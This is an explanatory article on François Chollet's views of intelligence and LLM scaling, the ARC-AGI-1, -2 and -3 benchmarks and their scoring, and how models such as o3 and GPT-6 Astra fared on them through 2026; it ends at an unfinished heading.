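# François Chollet on X: intelligence, ARC-AGI and doubts about language models

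## What Chollet means by intelligence, and why he doubted language models up to late 2024

François Chollet is a French software engineer and AI researcher who created Keras, a popular open-source library for building neural networks. He spent nine years at Google before leaving in late 2024 to start an AI company. He also designed ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that most people find easy but AI systems struggled with for years. In June 2024, he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize, a competition offering more than a million dollars for solving ARC-AGI. TIME profiled him that year as one of the most influential people in AI. On X (@fchollet), he argues that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and Chollet holds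 that making them bigger will not produce intelligence in this sense.

### The 2019 definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), published three years before ChatGPT's release, Chollet objected to how AI researchers measured progress. They pitted AI against people at chess, Go or video games and treated a win as a step towards general intelligence. But a developer can make a system skilled at any task known in advance, either by writing knowledge into it or by feeding it training data, and neither method shows how the system would do at something else. A human chess champion must have learned the game, so the skill is evidence of an ability to learn, but the same inference fails for a machine. Chollet's example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It beat top professionals after 45,000 years of simulated play, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than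 100 characters, and ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release.

He therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Simplified, his formula is:

> intelligence = average over tasks of [ value of the task × skill reached × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

The full version also averages over a system's possible courses of training, so a system that succeeds only sometimes scores lower. The terms come from algorithmic information theory, where the complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. L is the length of the shortest program that solves a task well enough.

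- Priors are the share of L that the system's initial state already supplies.
- Experience is the relevant information that each training step offers and that the system has not yet absorbed, summed over all steps and divided by L.
- Generalization difficulty is the share of L still missing for someone who holds the system's initial state and the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training examples. If that program also copes with the test cases, the difficulty is zero.

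As an invented example, let L be 100 bits, and let two systems start with 20 of them and end up solving the task equally well. One system sees three demonstrations, which supply the other 80 bits, so its priors are 0.2 and its experience is 0.8. If the shortest program that fits those three examples would still lack 40 bits, the difficulty is 0.4. With value and skill both set at 1, the score is 0.4 ÷ 1.0, or 0.4. The other system needs a million demonstrations. It learns little from each, so later ones still contain information it could have learned earlier, and Chollet's sum counts that information every time. If the total is 10,000 bits, its experience is 100. The shortest program that fits a million examples would lack much less, perhaps 4 bits, so the difficulty is 0.04. The second system's intelligence score is 0.04 ÷ 100.2, or about 0.0004, a thousand times lower than the first's for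 the same skill.

The formula counts only information. Chollet left out computing power, time and energy, but listed them as further kinds of efficiency that others might want to add. Nobody can calculate the score exactly for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given output. He offered the definition as a guide for research and said it was not the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a comment in the form of a dialogue, reaches roughly the same conclusion, that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but the "sprawling intuitive notion" probably does not reduce to it.

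### The puzzles

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC (now ARC-AGI-1), to approximate the measure. It had 1,000 tasks: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that he kept private. Each task shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns an input grid into an output grid. The solver then gets a new input and has to draw the output from scratch, including choosing its height and width. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, with ten possible colours. The original rules allow three tries and give no credit for a nearly correct grid.

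In one of the tasks that Chollet reproduces, the solver has to find the object that appears most often. The input grid contains several small shapes, some of them repeated, and the answer is just one of them. A person might begin by grouping neighbouring cells into objects and seeing which one appears in the output. It could be the biggest shape, the highest or the most common. Each further pair of grids rules out some of these guesses. Once only "the most common" fits every pair, the solver counts the shapes in the test input and draws the most common one.

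ARC tasks require very little knowledge. Chollet limited them to what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, the assumptions about objects, goals, small numbers and geometry that humans seem to have from birth. He excluded language, arrows and pictures of real things. Every task has its own rule, and developers of competing systems are not supposed to have seen the test tasks, so practice should help as little as possible.

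Chollet acknowledged weaknesses in ARC. He had not measured how much generalization the tasks demand, he had no evidence that a good score predicts success at anything else, and he thought that 1,000 tasks might overlap enough to permit shortcuts. It is still unclear what a score predicts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), raises the possibility that the benchmark measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet uses AGI to mean a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

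### Why scale would not be enough

By 2024 LLMs were matching people on most benchmarks, and Chollet's posts used the 2019 distinction to criticize them. On 31 March and again on 14 May he argued that skill is no sign of intelligence, since even a lookup table can be superhuman. The paper had made this argument with a table that stores video game situations with a good move for each, and treats any new situation like the nearest stored one. With unlimited recorded play, the table wins. It can even handle situations slightly different from the stored ones, which Chollet calls local generalization, the ability to handle new cases that resemble densely sampled training data. Adding data improves the table's play but doesn't let it handle situations unlike those in the data. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would show broad generalization, and people show extreme generalization because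 they can take up entirely new kinds of task.

His case against scaling starts from the premise that an LLM is something like this table, but much better compressed. In 2023 he compared a model to a database of millions of "vector programs" and a prompt to a search query. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the passage on his weblog. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. In this account, LLMs can generalize only because of compression, since a model has too few parameters to store every input with its output and must learn in training to build new programs from pieces of old ones.

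Chollet argues that if a benchmark contains only problems whose solutions a model could have memorized, scores will rise with the number of solutions stored, and therefore with training data and parameter count. He thinks this fully explains the scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with size. He has never disputed that scaling helps, but he denies that these benchmark gains are gains in intelligence.

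Chollet's doubts rested mainly on the premise that deep learning generalizes only locally, as he posted on 20 October 2024. Training fits a smooth curve to data, and he trusts that curve only where the data are dense. Four days after the post, he told an online audience that this limit was intrinsic to the whole method. As evidence, he pointed to problems that models could solve only in familiar versions. They could decode a Caesar cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, if the shift was common online, but they failed on unusual shifts. They could say how many sisters Alice's brother has, but only when the numbers in the riddle were familiar. On 17 February 2024 he also recalled that he had tried and failed in 2016 to train networks on first-order logic, the formal language of "all" and "some".

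Finally, no training set can cover a world that keeps changing. Chollet compares stored skills to a road network and intelligence to a road-building company, because only the company can help someone reach a new place. He says people adapt to new situations with little data. On 12 March 2024 he argued that neither the senses nor the volume of data explains human ability. He was rejecting a common objection, that the senses deliver far more data than any collection of text, so people only look efficient. The objection matters because experience is in the denominator of his formula. If childhood amounted to a huge training run, humans would lose much of their lead.

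The most vulnerable step in Chollet's argument is from the claim that language models are fitted curves to the claim that they can generalize only a short way. In 2019 he allowed that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalize more strongly, and asked only that their developers measure it. By October 2024 he was treating the limit as one of principle, but his new evidence consisted of mistakes by particular models, which a later model could stop making. He had already offered an answer to this objection in an August 2024 lecture, summarized in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, where he attributed apparent progress in the models' weak areas to superficial, brittle fixes. Sometimes that is surely right, but then only a test that nobody can patch models for in advance could settle the matter, and ARC was the best one he had.

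His alternative was program synthesis, which searches for a short program that explains a few examples and then runs it on new inputs. The search combines simple operations (rotate, copy, count) until some combination turns every demonstration input into its output. Two or three examples can be enough, whereas a neural network needs a dense sample. The number of possible programs grows rapidly with their length, but Knoop and Chollet report that brute-force search still won the first ARC competition in 2020 with 19%, while GPT-3 scored zero. Chollet wanted deep learning to guide the search. A network would judge which partial programs look promising, much as a chess player's intuition picks out the two or three moves worth calculating.

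### The debate with Dwarkesh Patel

In June 2024, on the day the ARC Prize opened, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the case for scaling to Chollet in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Patel suspected that "memorization" was just a label, since nobody says that a child who can solve any algebra problem has memorized algebra. He argued that bigger models pick up more general patterns than smaller ones and that human intelligence varies along a smooth range, so models might be at the low end of that range and improving.

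Chollet conceded more of this than his posts suggest. He said that humans mix pattern matching with reasoning all the time and that LLMs have some degree of generalization. When Patel proposed that LLMs already cover the earliest part of the spectrum, Chollet answered "I think so." But he disagreed about what comes next, because he thought that a curve can take a system only so far and that going further requires a different kind of model.

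Patel's best example was Gemini 1.5. Google had given the model a grammar book and a dictionary of a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and it could then translate into that language. Chollet said he would assume the model had found the required template in its vast training data. He gave no evidence for this, and an explanation that can attribute any success to an unseen template is hard to disprove. So he relied on ARC instead. The solution to any of its puzzles is a very simple Python program, and a model able to compose new programs ought to find it.

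He also told Patel he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the fly to tasks that were truly new relative to its training data. He said a model that scored 80% on ARC would "quite possibly" put the field on track for AGI, so long as nobody had trained it to anticipate the test. The best LLM result at the time was 35%, from a small model by Jack Cole. Cole had trained it on millions of generated puzzles, which Chollet held against it, and then retrained it briefly on each test puzzle, which Chollet admired. Chollet said the score dropped to 1 or 2% without the retraining. His objection in June 2024 was to frozen models, and he already accepted that an LLM that adapts while solving a problem is a different case.

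They also disagreed about which work could be automated. Chollet granted that memorization could automate almost any task that stays the same, but he thought software engineering involved too much novelty for that and expected there to be more engineers in five years.

He criticised OpenAI most harshly, saying it had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He blamed it for ending the open publication of frontier research and for setting off a wave of hype that drew money and people into LLMs, which he called an off-ramp on the way to AGI. In 2015 or 2016, he said, a thousandth as many people had made faster progress because they were exploring more directions. There is good evidence for the complaint about secrecy, since OpenAI's report on GPT-4 contained no technical detail, as Knoop pointed out in the same conversation. But the estimate of 5-10 years is unsupported,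 because it assumes that LLMs lead nowhere near AGI, which was what he and Patel were arguing about.

### Eight thousand programs per puzzle

Ryan Greenblatt (2024) answered with a test result the same month. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he reported 50% on ARC's public evaluation tasks using GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model that he had not retrained. He showed it each puzzle as an image and as text, along with handwritten examples of careful reasoning, and had it write about 5,000 Python programs per puzzle to implement the hidden rule. He picked the 12 most promising programs, showed GPT-4o their outputs, and had it attempt around 3,000 repairs. He then submitted the three most common answers from programs that reproduced every demonstration.

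The repairs alone raised the score from 37% to 50%. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points, and Greenblatt estimated that reaching 70% would take about two million programs per puzzle. The work took six days and, as he told a commenter, cost around $40,000. He tested on 100 randomly chosen puzzles, so the standard error is five points. His result is hard to compare with human performance because the usual human figure of 85% comes from the easier training tasks, on which his system scored 72%.

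Commenters under *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* soon disputed the claim that the result was state of the art (SoTA). The earlier record of 34% came from the harder private tasks, and the same older system had scored 52% on the public ones. The public tasks were also probably in GPT-4o's training data, since they are on GitHub. The ARC team then helped to run Greenblatt's method on a semi-private set of unpublished tasks available for testing commercial models. With 2,048 programs per puzzle, it scored 43% and took first place on that leaderboard, so contamination could not explain much of the result.

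Greenblatt argued from this result that three claims cannot all be true: that a decent ARC score requires at least a little learning about each new puzzle, that picking the best of some 6,000 programs does not amount to learning, and that LLMs never learn while they run. He rejected the third, reasoning that 6,000 random Python programs would contain nothing useful, so GPT-4o must have got close to the right rule from the demonstrations in its prompt.

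Chollet saw the result as support for his own approach. He replied that deep learning models help navigate the space of programs, which reduces the discrete search enough to make it tractable, and he pointed to a talk he had given in Davos that March with the same idea. In October Knoop added the objection that the method was inefficient. He and Chollet said that beating ARC this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle, whereas a person sees a couple of possible rules and checks them.

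Greenblatt's result refutes Chollet's claim to Patel that LLMs only fetch stored programs and do not compose new ones. A model limited to fetching could not have written working programs for half of these puzzles, even in thousands of attempts, unless it had already stored the right programs, in which case ARC was not testing novelty. Knoop's point about cost does not change this, because drawing more samples uses computing power, which Chollet left out of his 2019 formula, and adds no new demonstrations.

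His view of architecture held up better. GPT-4o alone scored around 10%, and the improvement came from a loop that a person had built around it to write, run and select programs. In a long post reproduced in *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, he says that LLMs cannot adapt to novelty, at least until someone puts them in a search loop or has them adapt at test time. But his view is broad enough to fit Greenblatt's result a little too easily. One commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that if an LLM plus a Python interpreter counts as a hybrid of neural and symbolic methods, the claim that such hybrids are necessary has little content. Another replied that the claim would still be false if an LLM solved ARC by reading the puzzle and writing out the answer.

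By then it was getting hard to tell a model from a search. In September OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to work through many steps before it answers. ARC Prize noticed that o1's accuracy rose with computing time much as Greenblatt's had risen with the number of programs.

On 9 November 2024 Chollet posted that a system that could really reason would have two main components, deep learning and discrete search. He expected some people to say that such a system showed deep learning could reason after all, while he would take it as proof that deep learning had not been enough. He committed to this interpretation before seeing the evidence, which few people in this argument did. But he didn't explain how an outsider could tell whether a company's unpublished model uses search, and six weeks later OpenAI announced o3's ARC-AGI scores.

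## How he read o3 and the reasoning models, December 2024 to 2025

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1. Both are reasoning models, which work through many steps before they answer. Chollet published o3's scores on ARC-AGI-1 the same day, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). On the 100 semi-private tasks, o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per task. With 1,024 attempts per task, which took about 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%. GPT-4o had scored 5%.

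ARC Prize first estimated that the cheaper setting cost about $20 a task. OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize worked from the prices of other OpenAI models. It later raised its estimate to $200 and then lowered it to $26. Its estimates for the expensive setting range from $3,400 to $20,000 a task. Chollet pointed out that a person would solve a task for about $5.

He called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. But he did not think o3 was AGI. It still failed on some puzzles that people find very easy, and early tests suggested that it might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder version he was preparing. He expected a smart person to score over 95% on that version without training. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

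Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that Chollet and Knoop had always been clear that beating ARC-AGI wouldn't imply AGI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected Brown's post and many other reactions in *o3 oh my* (2024).

### Training on the puzzles

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, wrote that this raised serious questions about the announcement. Rythm Garg of OpenAI answered that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the company had done no extra fine-tuning of the final model for ARC. *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(* objects that this denial does not rule out reinforcement learning on the same puzzles, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and training strengthens whatever led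 to correct answers.

The rules allowed OpenAI to do this. The training set is meant to teach systems the basics, and Mowshowitz noted that the previous record holders had trained on far more puzzles, many of them synthetic. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction, wanted to know whether o3 could do as well without this training. She wrote in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) that ARC had attracted her because a solver should need hardly any training on such puzzles, and that this was partly why the methods of the 2024 competition's winners had disappointed her. Chollet had set a similar standard in June, when he told Patel that a high score would count only if nobody had trained the model to anticipate the test. In December he disclosed the training and said that ARC Prize had not tested a version without it, but he still called the result a breakthrough.

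The best evidence on this question came in April 2025, when OpenAI released a different version of o3 that it had not trained directly on ARC. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that this version scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. The drop from 75.7% may be partly due to the lack of training on ARC puzzles, but OpenAI had also tuned this version for chat and given it less computing power. Its 53% is still about ten times GPT-4o's score, so direct training on the puzzles cannot account for most of the improvement over GPT-4o.

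The AI researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar raised a different doubt, about what the older models' low scores meant. LLMs receive the grids as long strings of digits, and he found that they do much worse on bigger grids, while size hardly affects people. When he enlarged the puzzles without changing the solutions, o1-mini solved 80% fewer. He thought o3 was the first model that could reliably read grids of the usual size. If he is right, some earlier models failed because they lost track of the input, and Chollet was too quick to infer from their scores that they lacked fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

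### Search, or one long answer

Chollet explained o3 using his existing theory that ordinary LLMs only fetch stored programs. He conjectured that o3 composes new ones by searching through possible chains of thought, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero searches through possible chess moves. Each chain is a list of steps in plain language that works like a program, and a second model presumably judges which chains look promising. He called this speculation, but in the same article he wrote that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything" and that its performance was "a clear confirmation" that guided search over programs works. The idea spread quickly. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, doubted that o3 still qualified as an LLM.

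OpenAI's staff described something simpler. Nat McAleese wrote that o1 was "just" an LLM trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from scaling up that training. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, defended this account with arithmetic in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024). At o1's prices, $5,000 per puzzle would buy about 80 million tokens (fragments of words), so many more than a single answer needs that people had suspected a search. But o3 had made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, which leaves about 78,000 tokens per attempt, a plausible length for one chain of thought. OpenAI could then simply have submitted the most common answer.

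ARC Prize's token counts support Lambert's account. On the semi-private set, o3 used an average of about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both settings, so the extra computing power went into more attempts, not longer ones. o3 could still have run a search inside each attempt, but the figures can be explained without one.

ARC Prize still held the search hypothesis but admitted that it was guessing. Its *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) lists o3 as a system with search, and o1 and R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as systems without it. Yet R1 scored 15.8% and o1 up to 35%, three to seven times GPT-4o's score, so by that classification a good part of the progress had come without search. The analysis also weakened one of Chollet's criticisms. He had written that o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had labelled. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a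 variant of R1, by reinforcement learning without such examples, and it scored 14%, almost as much as R1.

Some readers accused Chollet of putting o3 in a new category to avoid admitting that an LLM had beaten his test. His best defence is his post of 9 November 2024, where he had already said that real reasoning would take discrete search as well as deep learning. He also acknowledged that o3 was not quite the system he had recommended. o3 writes its programs in ordinary language, so it cannot run them and compare the output with the demonstrations, as Greenblatt's method did with Python. It has to rely on another model to evaluate them, and that evaluation might be wrong on unfamiliar problems.

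But the November post also counts against Chollet, because in it he made discrete search a requirement. If McAleese and Lambert are right, o3 is a neural network that writes long answers and at most takes a vote among them, so by his criterion it should not have been able to adapt as it did. He could reply that writing a chain of thought is a kind of search, but then it is hard to say what result would have proved him wrong. He did not invent his interpretation after the fact, so the accusation of bad faith fails, but he treated a guess about an unpublished design as confirmation of his theory. His narrower claim, that training bigger models on more text would not have produced these scores, does not depend on that guess.

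### Non-zero fluid intelligence

On 6 January 2025 Chollet played down what passing ARC-AGI-1 meant, in a post that Willison quotes. He called the benchmark the simplest test of fluid intelligence he could design. He said a system that failed it had almost no ability to cope with unfamiliar problems, and that passing showed "non-zero fluid intelligence" but very little about how much.

In another post that month he argued that scaling models about 10,000-fold had left their scores near zero until test-time search arrived. The scores of models that answer straight away fit this well. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4o 5% in 2024, and GPT-4.5, a still larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025, about 10%. But these scores don't show that scale was unimportant to o3, since the new training may only work on a model that is already large. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had made a similar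 point about an earlier technique, training on human feedback. In a remark that Lambert quotes, he said models had been scaled up because they "weren't smart enough" for it.

Chollet calls what had changed test-time adaptation. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) use the term for any method by which a model adapts to a problem while solving it, such as searching over chains of thought or programs, or continuing to train briefly on the puzzle's own demonstrations. They report that every top team in the 2024 competition used some such method, and that the best entry scored 55.5% on the private tasks, up from a record of about 34%. These results support his view better than o3 does, because the teams' methods are known. But the term is too broad to settle much about o3. It covers both retraining, which changes the model's parameters, and writing a chain of thought, which only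 adds to the text the model is reading, as any LLM does with every word it writes.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize (2025) released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March. The puzzles again use pairs of coloured grids, but Chollet and his colleagues wanted to fix several faults in the first version. The entrants in the 2020 competition had together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by brute-force search, so nearly half of the test required little that Chollet would call reasoning. Four competitions had also used the same 100 private tasks and returned about 10,000 scores to participants, who could learn a little about the hidden puzzles from each score.

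The new version has 120 tasks in each evaluation set and leaves out tasks that brute force had solved. Its grids are generally larger and contain more objects, and most puzzles combine several rules. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into its matching hole. In another, the position of each object depends on where the previous one went, so the solver has to carry out every step in order. Others use symbols whose meaning is defined inside the puzzle, or rules that apply differently depending on context.

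To calibrate the difficulty, the team paid 407 people to solve candidate puzzles in supervised sessions. Participants received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each task they solved, typically in a little over two minutes. A task stayed in the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. ARC Prize therefore reports a human score of 100%, which the selection rule guarantees. That score is for the panel as a whole, and the average participant scored 60%.

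ARC Prize's figures from March and April 2025 compare the two versions:

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average person tested | 64.2% | 60% |
| o3 preview, six attempts | 75.7% | about 4% (estimate) |
| o3 as released, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.3% | 0% |

Chollet and colleagues treat any score below 5% as noise. The o3 preview had beaten the average person on the first test and scored close to zero on the second, while people did almost equally well on both. This is strong evidence for Chollet's January claim that passing ARC-AGI-1 required only a little fluid intelligence. But ARC Prize had designed many of the new puzzles after studying where reasoning models failed, so low initial scores were to be expected. The larger grids may also have made the puzzles harder for models to read, as Bober-Irizar's experiment suggests.

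ARC Prize also began publishing a cost per task with every score, arguing that unlimited search could solve any ARC puzzle without being intelligent. Chollet's 2019 formula had left out computing power, but ARC Prize had capped spending on its public leaderboard since 2024, so its concern with cost predated o3. Low-cost systems improved fairly quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition, which closed in November, scored 24% on the private tasks at $0.20 per task.

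### Ndea

Meanwhile, Chollet was building the kind of system he had been recommending. In January 2025 he and Knoop announced Ndea, a research lab that combines deep learning with program synthesis. He described the plan in a talk later that year, summarized in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. A neural network would extract reusable pieces of program from large amounts of data and store them in a library. For each new problem, the network would predict which pieces might be useful, and a search would assemble them into a program. The system would add any new reusable pieces to the library and so improve with experience.

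Ndea's approach addresses both limits he had seen in o3, because a computer can check these programs by running them and the system would not need human experts to label its reasoning. The risk for Ndea is that reasoning models overcome the same limits first. R1-Zero had already learned to reason without human examples, at least in areas such as mathematics and programming where software can check the answers.

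### The denial of August 2025

On 21 August 2025, Chollet posted a thread denying he had ever said that deep learning had hit a wall or that LLMs cannot reason.

His claims about deep learning mostly hold up. It was an essential part of every system he recommended, including Ndea's, and in December 2024 he wrote that it was not yet clear how far o3's approach might scale. He was arguing against the belief that bigger models and more data would be enough. But on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 he had said that existing methods had reached a plateau, and that October he called local generalization an intrinsic limit of deep learning. Few listeners would have heard much difference between a plateau and a wall. OpenAI released o1 three months after the podcast. Chollet can answer that o1 was a new method, not one of those he meant, but that answer depends on his disputed view of what reasoning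 models are.

His denial about reasoning is harder to defend. On 10 February 2024 he posted that LLMs "work via memorization and interpolation". In November he named discrete search as a main component of any system that could really reason, and in the o3 article he wrote that there was "no fluid intelligence" in the way ordinary LLMs work. Together these statements imply that an LLM without search cannot really reason. People who summarized his 2024 position that way were right in substance, though they left out his qualifications. He had granted Patel that LLMs generalize to some degree, and from December 2024 he credited reasoning models with real adaptation.

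## ARC-AGI-3 and his forecasts in 2026

By early 2026 ARC Prize no longer trusted its grid puzzles to measure how well models handle unfamiliar problems. The foundation explains why in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on its third test, which Chollet designed. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and learn from the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, almost every new puzzle resembles the practice ones. ARC Prize believes that this happened with both earlier tests, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta in its reasoning. Those are ARC's colours, but the prompt didn't mention ARC or its colour code. This strongly suggests that the model had learned from ARC data, which has been public since 2019, but not that Google had mass-produced puzzles.

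### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released on 25 March 2026, replaces the earlier puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64×64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by experimenting, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine rules the player has already learned.

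As before, the designers used no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They also wanted every game to be new, so they tested whether one program could solve two games and judged the games too similar if that program was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 private ones for the competition. The public games are easier and leave out many of the rules in the hidden ones.

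ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this again follows from how it selected them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Individual results varied widely. In one public game listed in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, six of ten players finished all seven levels and one finished none. At release, the leading models did far worse than people: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%.

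### Counting moves

These scores measure action efficiency, or how few moves a system needs compared with humans. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule for each level that a system completes:

> level score = (human baseline ÷ number of moves the AI made)², capped at 1.15

The baseline is the median number of moves among first-time players who finished the level. If the baseline is 10 and a model takes 20 moves, its level score is (10 ÷ 20)², or 0.25. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the weights rise from 1/15 for the first level to 5/15 for the last. If this is the fourth level, the model earns 0.25 × 4/15, or about 6.7% of the points for the game, compared with 26.7% for a player at the baseline. No game score can exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the total score is the average over all games.

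Squaring heavily penalizes extra moves. A model that finished every level of every game using five times as many moves as a human would score only 4%, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model failed to finish levels. Thinking does not lower the score, because the rule counts only moves that affect the game.

ARC Prize has made the scoring more lenient since release. The Decoder reported that the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten players. In April, ARC Prize switched to the median player and raised the score cap from 1.0 to 1.15. The higher cap lets a model make up for slow play on one level by beating people on another.

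### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, which tools it has and what it remembers between steps.

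With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally needs about as many moves as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more, even in games it could solve. Astra beat the median by so much that the change of baseline in April probably explains little of the result.

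The comparison favours Astra somewhat. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 a session and $5 for each game they finished, so they had no financial reason to use fewer moves, while Astra could reason at length before each move. With that reasoning, the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while a human attempt cost about $13 before bonuses.

### What the harness changes

Under the standard harness, Astra loses its hidden reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes it writes. The adapter preserves this reasoning and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can build on its earlier work.

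OpenAI had been arguing for such a setup since July, when its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company objected that agents do best when they remember what they have done. In its example, no leading model had got past the first level of a game with the official harness, but Sol finished all six with retained reasoning and compaction.

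ARC Prize had originally refused to use a harness for official scores, because someone who knows the games can write a winning strategy into it. In its own tests, one hand-built harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, so the harness seemed to supply knowledge of particular games and no general ability.

That objection does not apply to the adapter, which relies on general features that any developer can use. Human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago, so it is hard to see retained reasoning as outside help. ARC Prize's better argument for its standard harness is that one minimal interface allows a fair comparison between companies. It also believes that a future AGI should manage with notes alone. It now publishes both scores.

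TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is more critical, on the grounds that an assembled system scored 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. TNW adds that many outlets, itself included, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. intenex, a commenter on Hacker News, noted that the published scorecard listed an estimate of about 30% for Sol with retained reasoning. That makes the other comparison roughly 30% to 99.9%, so Astra did much better than Sol in either setup.

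Astra's scores without extended reasoning suggest that memory mattered more than long deliberation. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. The adapter should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the gain presumably came from a better record of the game so far.

### Scores at the end of 2026

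Models from Google and Anthropic soon came close to Astra's score. The table combines the scores on ARC Prize's *Results* page with the standard-harness scores that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports for the newer models.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, adapter | ARC-AGI-3, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | about 30% (estimate) | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 (September) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% | 62.7% |
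| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |

Scores on the grid puzzles are a poor guide to scores on the games. GPT-5.6 scored within a few points of its successors on the first two tests but far behind them on the third. Inkling 2 Small, a model Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. So Chollet was right that the older tests had missed something, even if the standard harness exaggerated how much.

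The annual competition excludes commercial models, since ARC Prize requires open-source entries that run without internet access. ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks and that Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but nobody claimed its $700,000 Grand Prize. Another entrant's model, trained from scratch with 76 million parameters and far smaller than typical LLMs, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. This is good evidence for Chollet's view that progress on these puzzles does not have to come from scale.

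### From ten years to five

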